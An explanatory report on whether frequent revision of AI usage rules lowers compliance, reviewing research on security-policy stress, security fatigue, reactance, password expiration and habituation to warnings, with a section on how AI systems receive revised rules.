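# Frequent revision of AI usage rules and its effect on compliance

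## What are AI usage rules, and how could revising them lower compliance?

AI usage rules set out how people may use an AI system or how the system itself must behave. Employers write them for their staff, AI providers for their customers, professional bodies for their members, and governments for everyone subject to their laws. The technology changes quickly, and the rules change with it. Anthropic, for example, promises to update its *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, "as our technology and the associated risks evolve".

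People and AI systems may follow a rule less when its text keeps changing. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, calls this the "whiplash" effect and warns employers that constant changes to an AI policy "can be worse than no policy at all". DORA gives no data to support this warning, and it also lists writing a policy once and never updating it as a pitfall.

Compliance means behaviour that matches the version of a rule now in force. An employee who carefully follows last year's version may therefore be out of compliance today without having changed their behaviour. Tightening a rule lowers compliance on the day the change takes effect, almost by definition, but how quickly and fully compliance recovers needs explaining.

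### How often three sets of rules have changed

The City of San José, California, is one example of an employer with AI usage rules. Its *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) apply to anyone who uses generative AI for city work, including contractors and volunteers. Users must keep confidential material out of any tool the city has not issued, verify the output against several sources, and label AI-made images. They must also return to the guidelines every quarter and check the change log for updates.

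OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), an example of a provider's rules, sets the conditions for using ChatGPT and the company's other services. The version in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits, among other things, real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, and automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing or credit without human review.

The European Union's AI Act is a law that bans some practices and puts duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems. The EU published it on 12 July 2024, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Two years later, the EU passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

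| Document | Changes to the text since January 2024 | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | 10 January 2024; 29 January 2025; 29 October 2025; 21 October 2026 (in force 20 November) | 9 to 13 months |
| City of San José, staff guidelines | 24 April 2025 | 19 months |
| European Union, AI Act | 8 July 2026 (in force 27 July) | about 2 years |

These intervals are longer than talk of constant change suggests. OpenAI has even slowed down, with nine of the fourteen entries in its log dating from 2021 and 2022 and only five from the years since. Part of the slowdown may reflect what OpenAI chooses to log, since in January 2022 it was still recording simple wording cleanups. In San José, an employee who checked the guidelines every quarter between September 2023 and April 2025 would have checked six times and found nothing new.

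Some publishers revise their rules within months. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), replaced a version that was six months old. Australia's Department of Finance has versions of its staff guidance dated March and April 2026, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, which drew on documents released under freedom of information. For privacy policies, a related kind of document, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) gathered 74 versions from eleven companies, or nearly seven per company, and found 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions.

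One person may also have to follow several documents at once. A San José city employee who signs up for a tool that the city has no contract for must follow the city's guidelines, any extra department rules, and the provider's terms. If a law also applies, there are four documents, and if each changes once a year on unrelated dates, the employee will face a change about every three months. One provider, Anthropic, sends emails about updates to five separate policy documents.

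Duties can also change without any change to the rules' text. The EU has amended the AI Act once, but the European Parliament's timeline lists seven milestones between February 2025 and August 2028 when parts of the Act begin to apply or fall due.

### Frequency, number, strictness and clarity

Revision frequency is how often the text of a rule changes. People often confuse it with the number, strictness and clarity of rules, understandably, since a single revision can change all three, as the Digital Omnibus did.

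The number of rules went up because the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. (The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as one new ban, the ninth, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on a vendor-run website, lists two.) Strictness mostly went down. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures that support such understanding. The main obligations for high-risk systems begin twelve or sixteen months later than planned. To make the rules clearer, the EU rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk, because providers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems qualified. The new definition excludes features that serve only convenience or user assistance.

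If compliance with the AI Act fell in 2027, nobody could attribute the fall to revision itself, because the amendment changed so much else. A fair test of revision frequency would compare, for example, a rule that changed four times with one of the same length, strictness and clarity that changed once.

Some revisions loosen the rules. *AI Usage Policies Revisited*, a survey of current practice by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes many companies making their AI policies more permissive. In April 2025, San José moved coding with generative AI from its prohibited uses to its high-risk ones. A programmer who missed the change and kept writing all code by hand broke no rule, and one who had been ignoring the ban moved closer to compliance without changing anything. People who miss a revision will therefore show up as non-compliant mainly when it made the rule stricter. A study that pools both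 kinds of revision could find no effect on compliance even if most staff had not read the revisions.

The clarity of a policy depends on its readers as well as its wording. DORA recommends that employers measure clarity by asking staff how well they can tell which tools they may use and whether the policy applies to their work. A revision could improve the wording but leave staff less sure of the rules if they no longer know which version is in force.

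Rule overload, a related idea, means having more rules, or more demanding ones, than a person can learn and apply while doing their job. Frequent revision can add to it because people have to learn each new version, but a long rulebook that never changes can also overload them.

### Knowing a rule, intending to follow it, and following it

Many surveys measure compliance intention by asking people whether they would follow a rule. Intention is easier to measure than behaviour but is no substitute for it, and knowing the rule is different from both. For example, an employee may know the AI policy, intend to follow it, and still paste a client's data into a chatbot at the end of a long day.

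People can also comply with a rule without knowing it. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), an interview study, describes companies that use firewalls to block outside chatbots. On that one point, even people who have never opened the policy comply with it.

Questionnaires sometimes fail to separate knowing a rule from following it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 59 of 65 respondents were unaware of an AI policy or unclear about it. The other six chose "Yes, and follows it", an answer that combines knowledge and behaviour. The 59 may well have been complying without knowing it.

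### Six routes from revision to lower compliance

If frequent revision does lower compliance, it could do so in at least six ways, and they would leave different traces in the data.

The simplest explanation is that people have not yet learned the new version. Compliance would dip after each revision and recover as people read the text or attended training, and their mistakes would be consistent with the old version. One manager in the interview study holds training for new and junior staff every six months. An employee could then work from an old version for half a year, and if revisions came more often than training, compliance would never fully recover between revisions.

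Staff may keep following an old rule out of habit even after they have learned the new one. If so, they would break the new rule more often under time pressure, and people who had worked for years under the old version would break it more often than newcomers. A block or a reminder at the moment of action should help much more than further teaching, which would help little.

Following rules also takes effort, and over time people can become exhausted by security demands and cynical about them, which is called security fatigue. If revising AI usage rules caused this kind of fatigue, compliance would fall as the total number of changes grew and would not recover in periods without changes. The decline would also spill over to rules that had not been revised.

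People may also stop reading notices of rule changes because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. OpenAI has a form for users who want to hear about policy updates, and San José relies on subscriptions and the quarterly check of the log. After several notices about trivial edits, or several checks that found nothing, people could miss an important change. If habituation were lowering compliance, each notice would get less attention than the one before, compliance would fall only for the changed rules, and it would recover once a manager told people about the changes in person.

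People may resent a rule change or doubt that it will last. Many of the EU's obligations for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a postponement came into force six days earlier. The political negotiations had given some warning, but a company that had prepared on time might reasonably decide to wait next time. In such cases, people would still know the rules but be less willing to follow them. This effect would be strongest after reversals and postponements, and should be weaker after a new rule that stays in place.

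Finally, when two versions of a rule are in circulation, people can use the ambiguity as an excuse to follow whichever is more convenient. They would then remember the old permissions and forget the new prohibitions, whereas ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions. DORA expects developers who are unsure of the rules to either hide their use of AI or avoid AI altogether. Avoiding AI breaks no rule, so a count of violations would miss that part of the damage.

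Several of these routes can lead to a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the job done that bypasses a rule or control. Tired and resentful people both use workarounds, so counting workarounds cannot identify the cause. Identifying it would require measuring the same people's knowledge, intention and behaviour before and after a revision. Poor knowledge would point to people not having learned the current version or read the notice. Good knowledge with weak intention would suggest resentment or fatigue. If both were good but behaviour lagged, habit would be the most likely explanation.

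### How an AI system receives its rules

A rule-following AI system is a language model, or an agent built on one, that works under rules set by its developer or operator. Those rules can reach the system through its prompt, documents it retrieves, or training, and how a revision reaches it depends on which of these is used.

The prompt is the set of instructions that the operator supplies with the task. It is part of the context, which is all the text a model receives before it produces an answer. The operator can revise the prompt quickly by replacing the text, and the next session starts from the new version. Developers who work with coding agents often keep these instructions in a file and edit it during a project. Changing an instruction during a long session can cause a problem because the old one may still appear earlier in the context.

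Some AI systems retrieve documents by searching a collection of files or the web and copying matching passages into their context. For these systems, removing old versions of a rule matters as much as publishing new ones. A stale rule is a superseded version that people remember or that remains in documents an AI system can read. The AI Act has left many of them. According to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*, most guidance still describes the law as it stood before 27 July 2026. The website has an interest in appearing more current than other sources, but if it is even roughly right, an assistant that looks up the EU's rules will often find the old ones.

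Training is the slowest channel. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it follows the rules. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that removed outdated guidance for models from before the "reasoning" generation, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and made smaller changes. OpenAI plans to publish new versions regularly, without a blog post for each. But editing the document does not alter any model. The developer has to train again, and models already in service keep what they learned earlier.

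A policy may need to be applied at more than one stage. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) proposes a format in which one written policy is used for synthetic training data, tests before deployment, and monitoring and enforcement while the application runs. If an owner revised the policy but updated only the run-time enforcement, the model would keep attempting things its guardrails forbid.

Only some of the ways that revisions could lower people's compliance could also apply to an AI model. Fatigue, ignored notices and resentment all depend on remembering earlier changes. A model that begins each session with the same parameters and a fresh context does not remember them, unless its operator has given it a memory or left the history in view. Other effects have closer counterparts in models. A model trained before a revision has not learned the new version, and behaviour from training may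 persist despite a new instruction, much as a habit does. Two versions in one context leave it unclear which applies, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model then follows the convenient one, the latest one or neither. These experiments are easy to run because a researcher can change one sentence of a rule, keep everything else fixed and repeat the task hundreds of times, which is not possible with office workers.

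### What other fields can and cannot tell

Most of the evidence about people comes from older kinds of rules, such as password policies, alerts in hospital software and clinical guidelines. It applies to AI usage rules only by analogy, and the differences are large. A password rule requires a small act at a fixed moment, and the computer can reject a password that breaks it. Hospital alerts interrupt a decision already under way, and clinical guidelines are written for professionals working in the field they trained in. An AI usage rule often governs behavior that an employer cannot easily see, and the tool saves the employee work whether or not the employer approves.

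Numbers from those fields therefore can't be applied to AI usage rules, but a mechanism and the pattern it predicts might still apply. If doctors pay less attention to an alert each time it appears, that is some reason to expect office staff to skip the fifth e-mail about the AI policy. It is not a basis for estimating how many will skip the e-mail, or how many of those will then break the rule.

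## What happens when workplace security rules multiply and keep changing?

Employers had long, changing rules on information security well before they had any on AI. These rules cover how to choose passwords, when to encrypt a file, and who may see which data. Like AI usage rules, they take time from an employee's main job, and the employer often cannot see whether anyone follows them. Most of the research relies on surveys of how burdened employees feel and whether they would break a rule.

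### Overload, complexity and uncertainty

*Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss, 2014) uses the term security-related stress for the strain that burdensome, complex or ambiguous security requirements put on employees. It divides this stress into three parts. Overload means that security adds to people's workload and forces them to do more in less time. Complexity means that people need extra time and effort to understand the requirements, for instance because of jargon. Uncertainty means that the requirements keep changing, so people have to keep refreshing their knowledge and never build up experience.

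The questionnaires used to measure this kind of uncertainty cover more than how often policies are revised. Ament and Haag (2016) published their full list of questions in *How Information Security Requirements Stress Employees*. Like D'Arcy and colleagues, they adapted the questions from research on stress caused by new technology. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "There are constant changes in information security policies and procedures in my organization." A second statement is about constant changes in security technology, and a third is about new and unpredictable requirements. Someone whose employer replaced its login software every year but never changed its policy could therefore score high on uncertainty.

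All three statements also measure respondents' impressions, which Ament and Haag did not check against a record of actual revisions. People might disagree about whether two revisions a year count as constant change. The 165 respondents averaged 3.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so the typical respondent did not think that changes were constant.

Ament and Haag also wrote a fourth statement, that constantly changing requirements prevent the respondent from building a solid security routine. Several employees at a large financial company had told them this in interviews, but they dropped the statement because the answers to it did not fit the statistical pattern of the others. The remaining statements measure whether people notice change, not whether it gets in their way.

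### From stress to broken rules

D'Arcy and colleagues surveyed 539 employees from many organisations and industries. They presented scenarios in which someone violates a security policy and measured the employees' intention to do the same.

They expected stress to lead to violations through moral disengagement, the excuses that let people break a rule without feeling they have done wrong. People may tell themselves the act is acceptable, play down its consequences or their own responsibility, or blame the organisation. The survey included the statement "It is alright to share a password to get work done". Employees usually cannot get rid of a stressful requirement, but they can relieve the strain by caring less about breaking it. As expected, more stressed employees were more morally disengaged, and more disengaged employees had a stronger intention to violate the policy.

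The main analysis combines overload, complexity and uncertainty into one stress score, so its result is not specifically about change. The study's online appendix gives a separate correlation for each, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of stress | Average score | Correlation with intention to violate | Correlation with the three parts of moral disengagement | Correlation with perceived sanctions |
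|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 3.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Complexity | 3.01 | 0.39 | 0.41 to 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 4.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.26 |

Respondents reported more uncertainty than overload or complexity, but uncertainty was barely related to the intention to break rules. The correlation was 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 539.

The published correlations also give an estimated coefficient of about −0.15 for uncertainty when the other two sources of stress are held constant. Among people with equally heavy and equally complex requirements, those who saw more change were slightly less willing to violate the policy. This may be because employers who revise their rules often also enforce them more, which would explain why uncertainty is the only source of stress with a clear positive correlation with perceived sanctions.

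This calculation could understate the harm from change. Uncertainty and overload had a correlation of 0.55, and if constant change causes overload, controlling for overload removes that part of its effect. The data are consistent with change doing harm when it adds work or confusion, but provide little evidence that it does harm otherwise.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Someone who already shares passwords may call the rules burdensome to justify it. People who give high answers to one question may also do so for every question. D'Arcy and colleagues checked for this by including an unrelated question, which had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the main variables. A shared answering style is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this check does not show that stress came first.

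*Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues, 2018) replicated the original study with 150 employees of a large Canadian academic institution and confirmed its results. The original finding was therefore probably not due to its online sample. But the replication used the same method, and D'Arcy and colleagues recommend that future studies use other measures of stress and more rigorous designs.

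### Mixed results for change

Huang, Lin and Hsu (2024) analysed 342 survey responses in *Effects of Stress and Self-Efficacy on Information Security Policy Compliance*. They found that uncertainty, or how much change people saw, had a positive effect on self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out security tasks. Self-efficacy in turn influenced the intention to comply. A 2018 study by Chang and others had also found the unexpected positive effect of uncertainty on self-efficacy.

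One possible explanation is that people who regularly have to relearn the rules get better at it. Another is that confident people pay more attention to security and so notice more of the changes. Huang and colleagues still advise employers to control uncertainty as well as overload, which is hard to reconcile with their finding.

Ament and Haag found that stress from overload, complexity and uncertainty, which they combined in their analysis, lowered the intention to comply. So did the feeling that security monitoring invades one's privacy. But people who felt stressed by news of security breaches, or by colleagues and managers asking them to break rules, had a stronger intention to comply. The result for these requests is not very surprising, because someone who finds them stressful presumably wants to keep the rules.

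Uncertainty was only weakly related to the combined measure, so the negative effect may mostly reflect overload and complexity. The sample was also unusual, because Ament and Haag recruited through their own social networks and a class of master's students, and 70% of respondents had less than six years of work experience.

### Security fatigue

Malik, Goel and Sinha (2026), in *Security fatigue*, describe organisations that regularly tighten policies, update software and add guidelines. These changes cause stress, which over time wears down employees' capacity for self-regulation, roughly their ability to make themselves do tedious things. The result is security fatigue, and employees become lax about following the rules. If this account is right, a fifth small revision could do more damage than the first, even if both are equally easy to learn.

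In a study of 298 full-time employees in the United States, security fatigue was most likely when security requirements interfered with people's main jobs, according to the University at Albany's announcement of the research (Parker, 2026, *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses*). Fatigued employees may ignore warnings, reuse weak passwords or look for workarounds. Employees who felt able to manage security tasks, or who understood the risks, were more likely to keep complying even when fatigued.

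Malik and colleagues tested the effects of security demands and work impediments, so their results do not isolate the effect of frequent revision. In the workplaces they describe, policies become stricter and longer at the same time as they become more changeable. Parker reports that many disengaged employees had complied until constant demands wore them down. Confirming this would require measuring the same employees' behaviour over a long period.

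Other research on fatigue puts more weight on volume and complexity. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy published a study of the causes and consequences of fatigue in 2021, and D'Arcy discussed it in the Cyber Ways Podcast episode *Security Fatigue with Dr. John D'Arcy* (2022). The episode's summary lists complex requirements, complex policies and more communication about security as possible causes of less secure behaviour. It does not list change itself, but an employer that revises a policy normally has to send at least one more message about it.

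Fatigue does not always lead people to break rules. Hsu, Hung and colleagues surveyed 386 employees for *Examining formation and alleviation of information security fatigue* (2024) and found that evaluating people's behaviour could suppress the effect of fatigue on opportunistic security behaviour. Tired people may therefore still comply when someone is checking, but employers often have no way to check compliance with AI usage rules.

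Fatigue can also stop people from learning new rules. *Factors contributing to cybersecurity fatigue* reports that fatigue led employees to disengage from training and neglect security protocols. A test would then show that they did not know the current rules, although the underlying cause was fatigue.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that each person has a limited budget of effort for security. People comply until the budget runs out, then comply less.

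Choong, Theofanos and Liu (2014), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveyed 4,573 Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each. They estimated that changing passwords took an employee 12.4 hours a year on a 90-day schedule and 18.6 hours on a 60-day schedule, according to *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018).

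Suppose an employee is willing to spend 30 minutes a week on security, and duties other than changing passwords take 12 of them. Changing passwords every 90 days adds an average of about 14 minutes a week, for a total of 26, which is within the limit. Changing them every 60 days adds about 21, for a total of 33. The employee will then drop about three minutes of security work, although the two rules differ only in how often they require a new password.

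When a rule changes, an employee may neglect a different one. Employees can't skip a password change that the computer enforces, but they might stop checking a chatbot's answers against other sources because nobody would notice. A study that measured only compliance with the changed rule would miss this problem.

The same arithmetic applies to revisions of an AI policy. On the 90-day schedule, the employee has just over three hours a year to spare. If each revision takes 45 minutes to read and get used to, that is enough time for four revisions a year but not five. But a revision that removes a two-minute weekly task saves 104 minutes over a year, more than twice the time it took to learn. Frequent revision could therefore leave people with more time for other rules, if most revisions simplify the policy.

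The 30-minute budget, the 12 minutes of other duties and the 45 minutes per revision are made up. Seventeen interviews can show that people weigh the drawbacks of complying against the benefits, but not how large the budget is or how much it varies between people. Beautement and colleagues also argue that organisations can influence where people see the limit. *Comply or die is dead* supports the general idea with a larger set of interviews. The main reason its 126 interviewees gave for not complying was a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

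People who break rules only because they have run out of time should start complying again as soon as their duties fit the budget, but security fatigue could outlast a quiet month. Fatigue may also be connected to the budget, since *Security fatigue: a case study of data specialists* suggests that it can set in when security demands exceed what people will tolerate.

### Resistance to new restrictions

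People may also resist a new rule because it takes away a freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. A single announcement can provoke it, even in someone who is rested and has plenty of time.

Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model (CRCM) to explain opposing motivations to comply*, studied how 320 professionals would respond to a memo announcing a new security policy. The results largely supported their model, in which the organisation's control over its staff encourages compliance and reactance works against it.

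Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, studied what happens when an employer strengthens its existing policies. They surveyed 553 professionals about reactive computer abuse, which means misusing company systems in retaliation. Abuse was more common among people who felt the new policy restricted their freedom, partly because they trusted the organisation less. People given a good explanation of the change tended to trust the organisation more and feel less restricted, and advance notice made people more likely to find the explanation adequate. The severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant influence.

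Harsher punishment may therefore do little about resentment, but the results of Hsu and colleagues suggest that evaluating behaviour can help with fatigue. An employer would need to know which problem it has before choosing a response.

Reactance depends on whether a revision gives employees more freedom or less. San José's decision to stop prohibiting coding with AI gave employees more freedom, so they had little to resist. An employer that allows a chatbot for a year and then bans it is much more likely to provoke reactance. Both studies by Lowry and his co-authors concern responses to a new or strengthened policy, so they do not show whether people resist more or get used to it when an employer tightens its rules every few months.

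### Forced password changes

Most of these surveys have the same weaknesses as evidence on the effect of revision frequency. Respondents answered only once, usually about their intentions, and any measure of change was an impression. Forced password changes are closer to a field test, because the employer sets the interval and the computer enforces it.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied passwords from defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university made users change their passwords every three months and suspended the accounts of those who did not. The passwords were scrambled, so the researchers first cracked as many as they could. This left 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

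They then wrote a program that tried to guess a later password from an earlier one by making small edits, such as capitalising a letter, swapping one digit for another or moving a block of characters, starting with the most promising. The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker typing guesses into a login page could break into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. In accounts where the user had made such edits before, the best version of the program succeeded 63% of the time.

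These figures are probably higher than they would be for all users, because the sample left out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack. They are still more convincing than survey answers, because they come from passwords people used for their e-mail and payroll.

These users all complied with the rule, which was meant to lock out anyone who had learned the old password. In about two-fifths of the accounts, it would have failed to do so, and measuring compliance would not have revealed the failure. Something similar could happen with AI usage rules if, for example, an employee who must verify a chatbot's output against several sources only glances at two web pages.

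Stronger passwords did not reliably solve the problem. The program succeeded 54% of the time on the weakest fifth of accounts, 22% on the next fifth, and between 40% and 44% on the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard to choose a good password may not want to do it again three months later, though they say this needs further testing. If they are right, frequent repetition weakens a demanding rule more than an easy one.

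Habib and colleagues surveyed 356 people with workplace passwords through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At their last password change, 67% had modified the old password and about 24% had chosen a completely new one. To study the effects of different intervals, the researchers compared people who had to change passwords at least every 30 days, every 60 days, and every 90 days or less often.

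How often people had to change their passwords made little difference. People with shorter intervals used the same methods to update their passwords as everyone else, and were no more likely to get locked out or to reuse passwords from other accounts. Sixty percent of respondents found updating annoying, and this did not depend on the interval either. The share who memorised their password varied, but with no consistent trend, from 68% for the shortest intervals to 40% for 60 days and 59% for the longest.

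This result suggests that people find an easy way to comply and keep using it, rather than becoming more fed up with every change. Of the respondents, 64% used the same strategy every time or most of the time. The worked example above may therefore overstate the time people spend complying with the 60-day schedule. The estimates from Choong and colleagues imply about three hours for each round of changes on either schedule, but people might get faster as they practise the same strategy.

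The study relied on people's memory of what they had done, and employers, not the researchers, chose the intervals. An employer that requires monthly changes may also give better support or employ more security-minded people. Still, few studies compare groups by how often a requirement recurs, as this one does.

### How NIST changed its own rule

NIST's guidelines apply to US government systems, but other organisations also look to them. The 2017 edition said organisations should not require periodic password changes. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned this advice into a ban by using "SHALL NOT", which they define as a requirement "from which no deviation is permitted".

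In answering questions about the earlier edition, NIST said that people tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, and then often make a predictable edit. NIST still required a change when there was evidence that a password had been compromised. Research by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim about predictable edits. The claim about weaker passwords is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced changes, and 66% of respondents in the study by Habib and colleagues thought their new password was about as strong as the old one.

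Many people still believed in the old rule after NIST abandoned it. Hickford (2024) wrote in a public comment to NIST, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, that many security professionals still thought the agency recommended regular changes, seven years after it had advised against them. This is one person's experience, but Habib and colleagues found a similar attachment among ordinary users. Almost half said they would keep changing their password periodically if their employer dropped the requirement, and some called it a habit. Only 10 of the 260 people with an expiry policy thought their passwords should never expire.

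A security manager who still forces employees to keep changing their passwords is now violating the NIST standard by following its old advice, though employees who change theirs voluntarily break no rule. People had many years to learn this single reversal, so frequent revision cannot explain their ignorance of it.

### Changing a secret and changing a rule

Password expiry is still an imperfect test of frequent rule revision, because the rule itself usually stays the same. Throughout the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, users at the University of North Carolina had to change their passwords every three months under a single policy, so they had no new rules to learn.

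Changing a password differs from changing an AI policy in ways that affect what people can get wrong. An old password fails at the next login, but an employee can follow an old policy for months without noticing. People also choose their own new passwords and can keep them close to the old ones, whereas the employer writes the new policy and may change it completely. Employees only have to remember a password, but they have to read and understand a policy and apply it to new situations. Password studies can therefore show how people respond to repeated demands for effort, but they provide little evidence about whether people learn a revised rule or confuse it with the previous one.

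A survey by Shay and others covered a university that had substantially changed its password policy. Even after that change, only 30% of respondents created an entirely new password, and 19% had trouble remembering it, according to Habib and colleagues. The 30% is not far above the 24% that Habib and colleagues estimated for their own respondents. Employees may treat a revised AI policy the same way, adjusting their old working habits instead of rethinking them.

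## Do people stop noticing announcements and alerts?

An employee who overlooks the announcement of a revised rule will probably keep following the old version, however willing they are to comply. One reason people might overlook it is habituation, which researchers have studied mostly with security warnings on computers and phones, and less with the reminders that appear on doctors' screens.

### How habituation works

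When people first see a signal such as a pop-up box, the brain forms a mental model of it. The next time a box appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two are similar enough, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the box. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) takes this explanation from research on the nervous system. It implies that a box with a new look should get attention again, and that a familiar box should regain some attention after a break, because the model fades from memory.

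Security fatigue involves exhaustion, but a habituated employee can be well rested and in favour of the rules and still close a familiar box without reading it. Habituation can also set in within minutes. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people responded increasingly quickly to a recurring notification until their response times levelled off at about four exposures.

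Hospital staff and researchers often use "alert fatigue" for any tendency to ignore alerts, whether or not anyone is tired. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said, unprompted, that the alerts in the hospital's record system were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

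### Security warnings over days and weeks

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, tested warnings that change their appearance each time. Brain scans of 25 people showed less habituation to these warnings than to ordinary ones in regions related to attention. Mouse movements in a second experiment, with 80 people, also suggested less habituation. But the experiments covered only single sessions, so the benefit might have worn off once people got used to the variety.

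Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people every day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same design and another 20 in four different designs, which added a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers measured attention by counting fixations, the points where the eyes pause.

The average number of fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight, it rose by an average of 0.37, recovering about half of that day's decline. The decline with each repetition was about a third smaller for warnings that changed their appearance. Overnight recovery was no better for these warnings, although the researchers had expected it to be.

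Lying in a scanner and looking at 260 images a day is very different from working in an office, and the experiment measured attention rather than compliance. The researchers' second experiment measured what people did on their own phones. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store without knowing that the researchers had built it. Every weekday they had to install and rank three apps out of ten. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do.

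The researchers told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting, so they all knew it, and the rule never changed.

At the start, students whose warnings always looked the same and students whose warnings kept changing in appearance both refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the first group refused 55% and the second refused 76%. Some of the decline may have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But nothing bad happened in either group, so this does not explain the 21-percentage-point gap between them.

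Each warning had a small effect, lowering the odds of refusing a forbidden app by an estimated 2.7% if the design was fixed and 1.2% if it varied. The large decline built up over about 71 warnings in three weeks. After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing were roughly twice as high, although this result was only just significant on a one-sided test.

An employee who receives five notices a year about an AI policy would need 14 years to see 71 of them, with a long break after each. If only those notices counted, habituation would hardly matter. The risk is greater if seeing similar messages also habituates people to policy notices.

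### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation carries over in this way. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click away a notification reporting their score. At some point, a security warning apparently triggered by an outside website appeared instead. Half the participants saw it after their first picture and the other half after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score notifications.

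The researchers used four warnings, two of which looked much like the score notification. The table shows the percentage of people who clicked through each warning, taking the risky option, calculated from the odds the researchers published.

| Warning | Looks like the score notification? | Clicked through, no earlier notifications | Clicked through, after 14 notifications | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
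| Website asks for location | Yes, closely | 25% | 46% | 2.60 |
| Browser add-on asks to be installed | Yes | 25% | 39% | 1.95 |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% | 1.00 |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% | 0.59 |

People had never seen these warnings during the task, but they were more likely to click through the two that resembled the score notification. The result for the add-on warning is weaker because it was significant only on a one-sided test. Few people clicked through the two dissimilar warnings in either position, so any carry-over to them was hard to detect.

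To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. If people were tired or bored after fifteen pictures, they should have responded differently to the duck too. Their responses did not differ significantly between the two positions in the sequence, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. People may still have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The session took only about five minutes, far less than the time between policy notices at work.

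A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that again found that habituation to notifications carries over to warnings. The effect was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. Staff may therefore be habituated to policy announcements before the first revision if their employer sends them in the same format as newsletters and event invitations.

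### Reminders in electronic health records

Doctors see far more alerts than most office workers, and their computers record every response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about one in five.

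The best-known result is that acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit (ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Ancker and colleagues based this figure on a comparison of clinicians' averages. A clinician who averaged four reminders per visit was about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder than a similar clinician who averaged three. The figure is easy to misread as meaning that a doctor who sees three reminders during one visit is 30% less likely to accept the third than the second, which the comparison does not show.

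They also found that acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that a clinician had already received for the same patient that year. This fits the idea that people stop responding to alerts that rarely contain new information.

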